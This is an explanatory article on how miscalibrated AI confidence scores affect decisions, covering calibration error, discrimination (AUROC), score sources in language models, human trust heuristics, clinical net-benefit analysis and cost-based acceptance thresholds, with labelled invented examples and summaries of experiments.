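# When AI confidence scores are miscalibrated: when they still help decisions and when they harm them

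## What a confidence score means and how it can be wrong

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, which is a number or phrase indicating how likely that output is to be correct. A person or an automatic rule uses the score to decide whether to rely on the output. The scores come from an uncertainty model, which is either part of the system or a method that engineers add to it. The uncertainty model can be wrong, just as the main system can.

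A clerk who pays a company's suppliers might use Document Intelligence, a Microsoft service that reads each scanned invoice and returns the date, the supplier's name and the total, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a total comes back as $4,310 with a score of 0.95, the clerk can pay at once or check the scan first. According to Microsoft's customer guide *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a score of 0.95 means that the reading is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and customers can use such scores to choose between automatic acceptance and human review.

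Ragsdale's *Introducing Confidence Scores* makes a weaker claim about the scores from a similar document reader, made by the company LandingAI. It warns that a score of 0.80 means only that the system was less certain than at 0.95, not that it has an 80% chance of being right. A clerk who switched between the two products would see the same kind of decimal beside the same kind of field, but the makers claim different things about what it means.

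### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the outputs are correct. If the clerk collects 100 fields that each have a score of 0.95, and 95 of them are right, the scores at that level are calibrated. If only 85 are right, the uncertainty model is overconfident, and if 99 are right, it is underconfident. One invoice can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because a field with a calibrated score of 0.95 is still wrong one time in 20. A test therefore needs many outputs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that it needs only two facts about each output: its score and whether it was correct.

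Suppose the company checks 1,000 fields by hand and gets these (invented) results:

| Stated score | Fields | Correct | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The calibration curve gives the actual rate of being correct at each stated score. Here the rate is 0.65 at a score of 0.60, 0.75 at 0.80, and 0.85 at 0.95. On a plot of actual rate against stated score, perfect calibration is the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. This curve is too flat, with scores that are overconfident at the top, where the clerk is most likely to trust them, and slightly underconfident at the bottom.

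Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as one number, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the outputs. For the table, that is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075, so the scores are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. The result depends on the grouping. Merging the two lower rows gives an average score of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.71. One row's overconfidence partly cancels the other's underconfidence, and ECE drops to 0.055 although no score has changed. Real scores take many values, so someone has to choose the groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice.

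For the best-known language models, the systems behind chatbots, a buyer often can't find even this number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine documents gave results on dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none reported calibration.

### Discrimination

Scores also differ in discrimination, which is how well they separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of their numerical values. Calibration does not capture this. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

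Suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct output with an incorrect one. The correct output scores higher in five of these pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC for the 1,000 invoice fields is much lower, about 0.62 with ties counted as half, because the 500 fields in the top group include 75 errors that the score does not separate from the correct fields.

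A system that is right 60% of the time and always gives a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because the score is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A clerk using it could accept every invoice or check every invoice, but could not use the score to choose which ones to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same example with 70%, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey of methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a method "may be well calibrated yet uninformative". Calibration is always relative to how cases are grouped, and Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe a scale of such groupings. This system is at the bottom, where all cases are in one group. At the top, each case is its own group, and the score equals the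 true probability for that case.

Conversely, scores can be badly overconfident and still separate correct outputs from incorrect ones perfectly. If six correct outputs have scores between 0.97 and 0.99 and four incorrect ones have scores between 0.90 and 0.94, confidence averages about 95% but accuracy is 60%. Every correct output still ranks above every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. A user who knew to accept only scores above 0.96 would accept no errors, but one who took the scores at face value and accepted anything above 0.90 would accept nearly all of the errors.

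*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a similar case. It compares five models that predict the chance that a person has chronic kidney disease. On 61 test cases, a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached an AUROC of 1.00, meaning that every patient with the disease scored above every person without it. But most of its probabilities were too high and lay above the cut-off for a positive result, so it flagged 14 of the 23 healthy people and its accuracy was only 0.77. The dataset was easy, since all five models reached an AUROC of 1.00, and such a perfect ranking would be unlikely in a clinic, but miscalibrated probabilities are more common.

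Calibration errors are also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Recalibration uses labelled data to adjust scores so that they match observed frequencies, for example by replacing every 0.95 in the invoice table with 0.85. The common methods preserve the order of the scores. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that they therefore cannot add discriminatory power that a model lacks. Shifting the numbers is enough to fix the kidney model, but it cannot help the system that always gives 60%. Methods that use further facts about each case can change the ranking, but this amounts to adding a new predictor. Even ordinary recalibration depends on the cases that supplied its labels. Gillis and Trappenberg note that its benefit shrinks under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was tuned on.

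### Where scores come from

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Its final step converts its internal values into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest commonly serves as the confidence score. This score requires no extra computation, but adding up to 1 does not make the probabilities match any observed frequency.

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Longer answers get lower products whether or not they are correct, so researchers often take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the fourth root is 0.9. The score still applies to only one exact wording, so it can be low for a correct answer that could be worded in many ways.

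A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, prompted models to report a number from 0 to 100 next to each final answer and divided it by 100. Models can also state confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure". Most people see stated confidence, in numbers or words, because chat users see the text of an answer and not the token probabilities behind it. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

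A confidence score can be based on agreement between repeated answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. The system answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Seven matches in ten runs give 0.7. When the answers are free text, someone must first decide which ones match. Semantic entropy, a method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), groups answers by meaning, putting two together when each implies the other, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Repetition takes computing time, but even a second run can improve the score substantially. On mathematics questions, Del and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 from a single stated confidence and 0.84 from two runs, by averaging the agreement score and the stated confidence.

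An ensemble applies a similar idea to separate models. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If four of five networks give a reading 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2, the average falls to 0.76, and the disagreement is also a sign that the reading is uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg treat such ensembles as the gold standard among the methods they survey. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one.

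No source of confidence scores is clearly best for language models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues found stated scores better calibrated than sampled answer probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement between answers better than stated confidence. Its own experiments suggest that these findings differ partly because the measurement method can change which signal looks better, even when the answers stay the same.

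### What people do with scores

Ragsdale's example of a mortgage lender includes the three main uses of confidence scores. The lender's software reads pay stubs, bank statements and tax returns, and LandingAI's system gives each passage and table cell a confidence score.

One use of a confidence score is to show it to a person, who can ignore it. LandingAI's display, for example, highlights text in yellow if it scores 0.95 or lower. Seeing a score can lead the reader to accept incorrect AI outputs (over-reliance) or reject correct ones (under-reliance).

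Another is automatic acceptance above a cut-off. If every passage in an application scores above 0.95, the application moves on without anyone looking at it. The decision threshold is the probability at which acting on an output becomes better than not acting, and it depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a wrong invoice total costs the company $40 and a check, which always finds the error, costs $2. Accepting a field with probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*) × $40 on average, which equals $2 at *p* = 0.95. So the company should accept at 0.95 or above, provided the score is a true probability. The scores in the invoice table are not. The 500 fields in the top row contain 75 errors, so accepting them all costs $3,000, while checking them all would have cost $1,000. LandingAI says its scores should not be read as probabilities, so its customers can't calculate a cut-off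 from costs and have to find one by trial on their own documents.

The third use is routing a case to a person. The lender's reviewer receives only the doubtful passages, corrects them and sends the application on. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on online platforms, where a model removes obviously prohibited content and people judge the ambiguous cases. A simple router sends a person every output that scores below the cut-off. A better one would compare the model's chance of being right with the person's. An output with a 70% chance of being correct should go to a reviewer who gets such cases right 90% of the time, but not to one who is right only 60% of the time.

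### The confidence heuristic and the plausibility heuristic

When people judge an output for themselves, they often use shortcuts such as the confidence heuristic, in which they treat expressed confidence as a sign that a statement is correct. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in theoretical work in 1995, and Price and Stone independently arrived at the same name in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, Price and Stone showed college students two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and also thought that advisor more knowledgeable.

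Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), pairs of students discussed which photograph showed a suspect and then picked one, but only one student in each pair had seen a good likeness. The better-informed partner was usually more confident, and the other did well to follow. This works as long as the speaker shares the listener's interests and expresses confidence in proportion to knowledge. An overconfident score fails the second condition. People also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people given to reflection rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain.

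The plausibility heuristic is treating an output as correct because it sounds right, reads well or fits what one already believes. It covers several effects that psychologists measured separately and that Brashier and Marsh (2020) bring together in *Judging Truth*. Hasher and colleagues showed in 1977 that people find a claim truer after encountering it several times. In 1999, as *Processing of veracity cues* recounts, Reber and Schwarz found that people called statements printed in black on white true more often than chance would predict, whether or not they were true, but called statements in hard-to-read yellow true only at chance level. These cues are also useful in daily life, because familiar claims are usually true. For example, people hear that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina far more often than they hear any one false alternative.

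Fluent writing is a less reliable sign of accuracy when it comes from a language model. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, which favours coherent prose over factual accuracy, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users assume an answer is right because it "sounds right". Readers without a confidence score are therefore also relying on a flawed guide, and a bad score should be compared with that guide rather than with perfect judgement.

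### Four views

Researchers disagree about how miscalibrated scores affect decisions. Some think a score helps only when it is calibrated. The experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* supports this view, since miscalibrated scores brought people almost no gain in accuracy. Others think distinguishing right answers from wrong ones matters more than calibration. They draw on work such as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), which traces part of a decision rule's regret (the value it loses compared with a stated better rule) to grouping loss, the error that remains when cases with different true probabilities receive the same score. A third view is that a score should suit its reader, because Vodrahalli and colleagues (summarised by Nalisnick and colleagues) found that people tended to decide better with scores skewed away from calibration. The most sceptical view is that present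 uncertainty estimates give false assurance, because nobody can observe the true uncertainty a model ought to express. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) defends this view for language models.

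## The view that a confidence score helps only when it is calibrated

The argument for this view is that people and automatic rules take a confidence score at face value. A rule only compares the score with a cut-off, and a person who can't check an output has little else to rely on. A score that is too high therefore leads both to accept outputs that needed checking, and one that is too low leads both to reject correct outputs. Without a score, the person would have to judge the output. A wrong score biases the decision, and the person can't tell from the score itself that it is wrong.

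Much of the support for this view comes from medicine. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead doctors and make their decisions worse. Medical statisticians have also worked out when a wrong probability is worse than none.

### Risk models that do worse than no model

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop it. The doctor acts, for example by ordering a biopsy, if the estimated risk reaches a decision threshold. The threshold reflects how harmful it is to miss the disease compared with acting unnecessarily. A doctor who orders biopsies at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, because the odds of cancer at that risk are 1 to 9.

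Net benefit uses these odds to put both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, t is the threshold, TP is the number of patients the model flags who have the disease, and FP is the number it flags who don't. "Treating" can mean any action, including a test. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, and treating everyone has a net benefit that depends on how common the disease is. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, call a model clinically harmful if it has a lower net benefit than either policy, since a doctor could follow either one without a model.

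In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk. A biopsy for everyone finds all 200 cancers but leads to 800 unnecessary biopsies, so the net benefit is 0.2 − 0.8/9, or 0.111. Suppose a model underestimates risk and flags only 400 patients, of whom 130 have cancer. Its net benefit is 0.13 − 0.27/9, or 0.100. The doctor would do better to ignore the model and order a biopsy for everyone, because 70 of the 600 patients the model puts below 10%, or 11.7%, have cancer.

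To find out when this happens, Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each of a range of models. They started with perfectly calibrated risks and distorted them without changing their order, so AUROC stayed the same. Miscalibration reduced net benefit, and some kinds made a model harmful:

| Error in the stated risks | Worse than treating everyone | Worse than treating no one |
|---|---|---|
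| Too high | Not found | At some thresholds above the disease rate |
| Too low | At some thresholds below the disease rate | Not found |
| Too extreme (low risks too low, high risks too high) | At some thresholds below the disease rate | At some thresholds above the disease rate |
| Too close to the average | Never | Never |

Risks that are too close to the average do no harm because they lead the doctor back to treating everyone or no one. Miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the disease rate.

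Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes in the abdomen, but the operation doesn't help if the nodes contain only benign tissue. The two researchers built a model to predict benign tissue from the records of 150 patients at a Norwegian hospital, where 52% had it, and tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, where only 27% did. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predicted probabilities were too extreme. The model did worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than assuming that no one's was at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges, but it was fitted to and tested on the same Indiana patients, so it looks better than it would on new ones.

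A better-known example is the Framingham score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Collins and Altman tested a version modified for use in Britain on a large group of general practice patients and found that it overestimated risk; 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease. According to Van Calster and Vickers, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one when the risk threshold for treatment was about 20% or more.

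These results show that miscalibration can make a score harmful, but not that a score must be calibrated to be useful. Hoessly (2026) gives the exact conditions in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. A model beats treating no one if the disease rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. In the invented example, 32.5% of the flagged patients have cancer, well above the 10% threshold, so the model easily beats treating no one. It does worse than treating everyone because 11.7% of the unflagged patients also have cancer, which is still above the threshold.

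A calibrated model can be expected to meet both conditions, so *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) describes this level of calibration as a guarantee against harmful decisions. Hoessly points out that such calibration is sufficient but not necessary. If a model doubles every patient's risk and the threshold for biopsy is 10%, a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a stated risk of 40% and correctly has a biopsy. Only patients with true risks between 5% and 10% get the wrong decision. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also notes that errors matter most for risks close to the threshold.

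A miscalibrated model can beat both crude policies and still do substantially worse than it would after recalibration. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues discuss such a model in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, and they count this shortfall as harm too. A supporter of calibration can therefore object that beating the two policies is a low standard. This is a good reason to recalibrate whenever labelled data are available. But someone who has only the uncorrected score must choose between using it and ignoring it, and with this model, using it is better.

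### People who receive good and bad scores

A doctor in these calculations always follows the threshold. Real people may ignore a score, so the argument also needs evidence that miscalibrated scores mislead them.

The experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found the largest effect. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the system to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still much better than the roughly 26% that participants in a pilot study got right alone.

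The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and the remaining five had medium confidence. Between the first and the final answer, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels (0 to 4).

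The measure of automation bias, a form of over-reliance, covers participants who had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. It is the ratio of how often they gave up their own answer to how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the AI's wrong answer had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. Most people kept the right answer in both cases, but high confidence made them more likely to give it up.

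Conservatism bias is a form of under-reliance in which people keep a wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one. The measure compares how often participants in this position kept their answer with how often they switched. It was 0.54 when the AI's answer had high confidence and 6.29 when it had low confidence, so people usually accepted right answers labelled high and ignored those labelled low. If the participants were about as good at the puzzles as those in the pilot study, most of them started with a wrong answer, so ignoring good advice probably led to more wrong final answers than following bad advice did.

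A separate online experiment tested a smaller change in the scores. Its 126 participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got 65.1% of these photographs right without help. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a percentage score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants completed 30 photographs without learning which answers were right.

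| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy (points) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 | 83% | 30% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 | 73% | 28% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 | 73% | 41% |

The under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that participants did not switch to. It looks very high because it includes photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI, so only the differences between groups matter. Participants switched to 27% of the correct answers from the calibrated AI and 17% of those from the underconfident AI. The over-reliance rate measures switches to incorrect AI answers and rose only in the overconfident group.

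These results fit the view that a confidence score helps only when it is calibrated. People missed good advice when the scores were too low and accepted bad advice when they were too high, and both errors reduced accuracy. The average participant was right 65% of the time without the AI, so an AI showing 60% confidence looks slightly worse than its user and one showing 80% looks much better, although both AIs were right equally often. The three groups reported similar trust in the scores.

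The evidence on inflated scores is mixed. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou) found that presenting an AI as more confident than it is can improve people's decisions.

### What the experiments changed

The puzzle experiment manipulated discrimination as well as calibration, so its large effect does not come from calibration alone. Calibration describes a set of outputs, so a single wrong answer with high confidence does not violate it. The researchers, however, sorted individual answers by whether the confidence label matched the result. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, high confidence always meant a right answer and low confidence always meant a wrong one, which gives an AUROC of 1. On the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, the labels were always reversed, which gives an AUROC of 0. The researchers themselves link miscalibrated scores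 to poor metacognitive sensitivity, the psychologists' term for poor discrimination.

The AI might also have been right more often on one set than on the other, which would affect the gains directly. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* does not state the number of right answers in each set, but readers can work it out from participants' ratings of how useful the advice was. The average rating was 2.21 for the eight calibrated puzzles and 2.09 for the seven miscalibrated ones, for a total of about 32.3 over the 15 puzzles. The average was 2.48 for puzzles labeled high confidence and 1.87 for those labeled low confidence. These averages give the same total only if seven puzzles had high labels and eight had low ones.

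A difference in the AI's accuracy can't explain why people gained more on the calibrated set, because the AI was slightly more accurate on the miscalibrated one. The seven high labels belong to the right answers in the calibrated set and the wrong answers in the miscalibrated set, so both sets must contain the same number of right answers. That number must be three or four, because the AI was right on ten puzzles overall and the medium-confidence puzzles included both right and wrong answers. The AI was therefore right on three or four of the eight calibrated puzzles (38% or 50%) and the same number of the seven miscalibrated ones (43% or 57%).

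A more serious problem is that every participant used the same system, and its confidence labels were almost uninformative. All participants saw all 20 puzzles. Three or four of the seven high-confidence answers were right, as were three or four of the eight low-confidence answers, and AUROC over these 15 puzzles was only about 0.53. The analysis divided the system's answers into those where the label happened to help and those where it happened to mislead. A well-calibrated system would also show a gap if its answers were sorted this way, because some of its confident answers would be wrong. The difference between 20 points and 2 is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but it does not measure how much a company would gain by recalibrating its scores.

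Differences between the puzzles may also explain part of the gap. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so each puzzle always had the same label. If the seven miscalibrated puzzles were harder, or if their wrong answers were more tempting, people would have gained less on them whatever the label. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

The experiment with photographs comes closer to isolating calibration. It kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and moved the average score up or down by ten points, with individual scores staying within 15 points of the average. If the three versions ranked the same answers in the same order, they had the same discrimination and differed only in their level of confidence. They probably did, but the design fixed only the average and the range. For the same reason, the "calibrated" version was calibrated only on average, and its answers at 85% did not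 have to be right more often than its answers at 55%.

With the level changed in this way, miscalibration lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one and a half photographs out of 30. That is a large part of the 11.9 points that the calibrated group gained, but much less than the 18-point difference in the puzzle experiment. The tasks and the people were different, so the two figures can't be subtracted from each other. A score that is ten points too high or too low is also a more ordinary fault than a label that points the wrong way.

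Both groups with miscalibrated scores also did better than they had done alone, but the AI's answers could have produced that gain without the scores. The experiments show that calibrated scores are better than miscalibrated ones. They do not show that a score helps *only* when it is calibrated, because that would also require a miscalibrated score to be no better than none, and neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answers without scores. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, participants who were told that the scores were miscalibrated relied on the AI too little and gained no more accuracy.

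### Calibrated scores that did not help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared people who saw an AI's confidence scores with people who did not, but the scores were well calibrated. The researchers asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Workers gained 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that its prediction was correct for similar people. The researchers checked that these scores matched how often the AI was actually correct.

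The scores led workers to trust the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, even in a version where they had to decide whether to let the AI make the prediction without seeing its answer. But their final predictions were not significantly more accurate than those of workers who saw no scores. This is consistent with the view that only calibrated scores help, but it shows that calibration is not enough. With only nine people in each of eight versions of the task, the test could have missed a modest improvement.

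Zhang and colleagues suggest that a score may improve decisions only if the person has information that the AI lacks. Suppose the AI gives a yes-or-no prediction with a calibrated score of 60%. A person who would be right 55% of the time on such a case should still accept the prediction, as should a person with no opinion. Overruling the AI because of the low score would make the result worse, even though the score is accurate. The score is useful only to someone who can do better than 60% on that case. In a yes-or-no task, the AI's preferred answer never has a calibrated score below 50%, so a person with no additional information should accept every answer, whatever the score.

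The design of the income task fits this explanation. To help the workers, the researchers showed them how often people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000, but they calculated these figures from the AI's training data. To give the workers knowledge the AI lacked, they also trained a version of the AI without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and told the workers that only they could see it. But leaving out marital status reduced the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so this extra knowledge was of little use.

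The people in the photograph experiment seem to have had more to contribute. Alone, they were right about 65% of the time and the AI was right 70% of the time, but with calibrated scores they reached about 77% together. They could do this only by correcting some of the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they recognised a street or a building. In such a task, a score can improve decisions by showing people when to trust their own answer, and errors in the score can reduce that benefit.

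A person can also acquire the missing knowledge after seeing the score. The workers in the income task had nothing to look up, but a clerk who sees a doubtful invoice total can open the scan and read it. The score is useful as long as it identifies the totals worth checking, even if the clerk doesn't know the correct total beforehand.

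## The view that telling right answers from wrong ones matters more than calibration

A user who knows that a system's scores run ten points too high can adjust for it, but scores that are just as high on wrong answers as on right ones are useless. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration causes a user to misread a score, whereas a score with no discrimination is uninformative. People who hold this view accept that miscalibration can lead to bad decisions, but they think it does so mainly through a badly placed cut-off, which someone can move, while poor discrimination limits what any cut-off can achieve.

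### The threshold rule

The calculation that gave the invoice company a threshold of 95% works for any pair of costs. If *p* is the chance that an output is correct, *k* the cost of a check that always finds the error and *e* the cost of missing an error, accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − k/e

If a check costs 1 and a missed error costs 5, the threshold is 80%. If a missed error costs only 2, the threshold is 50%. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold the same, because it depends only on their ratio.

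*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for choosing whether to act: act if the probability that acting is right exceeds a/(a + b), where *a* is the extra cost of acting when one shouldn't and *b* is the extra cost of not acting when one should. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, *a* is $40 and *b* is $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%. A fraud score of 10% should therefore stop the larger payment but not the smaller one, although both are probably legitimate.

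Language models that decide for themselves whether to answer don't reliably follow a rule based on their stated confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' own choices to answer or abstain with the choices such a rule would have made. Applying the rule to the models' stated confidence earned more, often much more, than letting the models decide, and the gap grew as the penalty rose.

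### When miscalibration changes a decision

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* works out what miscalibration costs someone who applies the threshold rule to stated scores. If the stated score and the actual rate of being correct are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is the same as it would be with a calibrated score, and miscalibration costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the average loss per output is

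calibration regret = s × |actual rate − threshold|

where *s* sets the scale of the costs. In the checking problem, *s* is the cost of a missed error. The loss depends on how far the actual rate is from the threshold, and the stated score matters only because it puts the output on the wrong side.

In the following invented example, checking an answer counts as a loss of 1 and missing an error as a loss of 5, so the threshold for checking is 80% confidence. All the scores are overconfident.

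| Stated score | Outputs | Actual rate | Errors | Cost of accepting all | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 85% | 60 | 300 | 400 |
| 85% | 300 | 70% | 90 | 450 | 300 |
| 70% | 300 | 60% | 120 | 600 | 300 |

A user who takes the scores at face value accepts the top two groups and checks the third, which costs 300 + 450 + 300 = 1,050. Checking all 1,000 outputs costs 1,000, so the user would do better without the scores. If the user moves the cut-off to 90%, they accept only the top group and check the other two, and the cost falls to 300 + 300 + 300 = 900. Using the scores is then better than checking everything, even though they are just as overconfident.

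The difference of 150 between 1,050 and 900 comes entirely from the middle group, where the stated 85% is above the threshold and the actual 70% is below it. The regret is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 for each of the 300 outputs. The other 700 outputs have scores ten points too high, but this adds no regret. If the middle group had been right 78% of the time, the regret would have been only 0.10 per output, even with a stated score of 99%.

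If a missed error means a loss of 2 instead of 5, the threshold is 50%, and every stated score and actual rate is above it. The user accepts everything, for a total loss of 540, and would do the same with perfectly calibrated scores. The expected calibration error is 11.5 points in both versions of the example, so it can't be used to tell whether the miscalibration does any harm.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* also proves that moving the threshold removes all the calibration regret if higher scores never go with lower accuracy. Recalibrating the scores and keeping the original threshold leads to the same decisions. In 2001, Elkan similarly recommended finding a new threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, because their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly.

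A single cut-off works less well if accuracy falls anywhere as the score rises. Suppose an invoice reader gives its highest scores to one supplier's invoices, on which it mistakes the order number for the total. Any cut-off that accepts the good readings with slightly lower scores also accepts these bad ones. Recalibration can help here because it can assign the highest scores a low probability of being right. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the accepted outputs if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the outputs above it. In a test on film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the amount of past data, and the condition failed when the test ratings came from a later period. Doku advises checking the condition on held-out data before using a cut-off.

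Real systems are sometimes badly calibrated but still rank their answers usefully. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested three sizes of GLiNER, a model that finds names of people, organisations and places in text. On three collections of text, its scores were badly overconfident, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.47, but AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86. Chaganti used part of the labelled data to choose a cut-off, then dropped names that scored below it in the rest and measured the change in F1, which combines the share of returned names that are right with the share of names in the text that the model finds. Most gains were between 0.01 and 0.06, but the medium-sized model gained 0.133 on informal online text and 0.143 on news articles.

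Chaganti observes that the cut-off helped most where calibration was worst, but bad calibration is probably not the reason. On those two collections, the medium model also had the lowest F1 of the three without a cut-off, so it had more errors to remove. Its AUROC was the highest, at 0.85 and 0.86, so its scores better separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) gives a similar result for three sizes of a language model that returns probabilities for each possible decision. The largest had a higher ECE but was the best of the three at sending doubtful cases elsewhere. When each model withheld the 20% of difficult decisions it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest and 92.5% for the smallest. The largest model was more accurate to begin with, but it still scored better on a measure that removes this advantage.

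### Errors that no cut-off can remove

Grouping loss can be present even when scores are perfectly calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a group of people to whom a calibrated model gives a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has it and only 20% of the other half do. A doctor who treats at a risk of 50% or more would treat both halves. Recalibration would leave the score at 60%, and no cut-off could separate people who have the same score.

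The top group in the checking example could contain a similar difference. Its 400 outputs are right 85% of the time, so the user accepts them all, at a cost of 300. But suppose 300 of them come from printed invoices and are right 95% of the time, while 100 come from handwritten ones and are right only 55% of the time. Checking the handwritten ones costs 100, and the 15 errors among the printed ones cost 75, for a total of 175. This would save the user 125, but the user would need to know which invoices are handwritten, which the score doesn't show.

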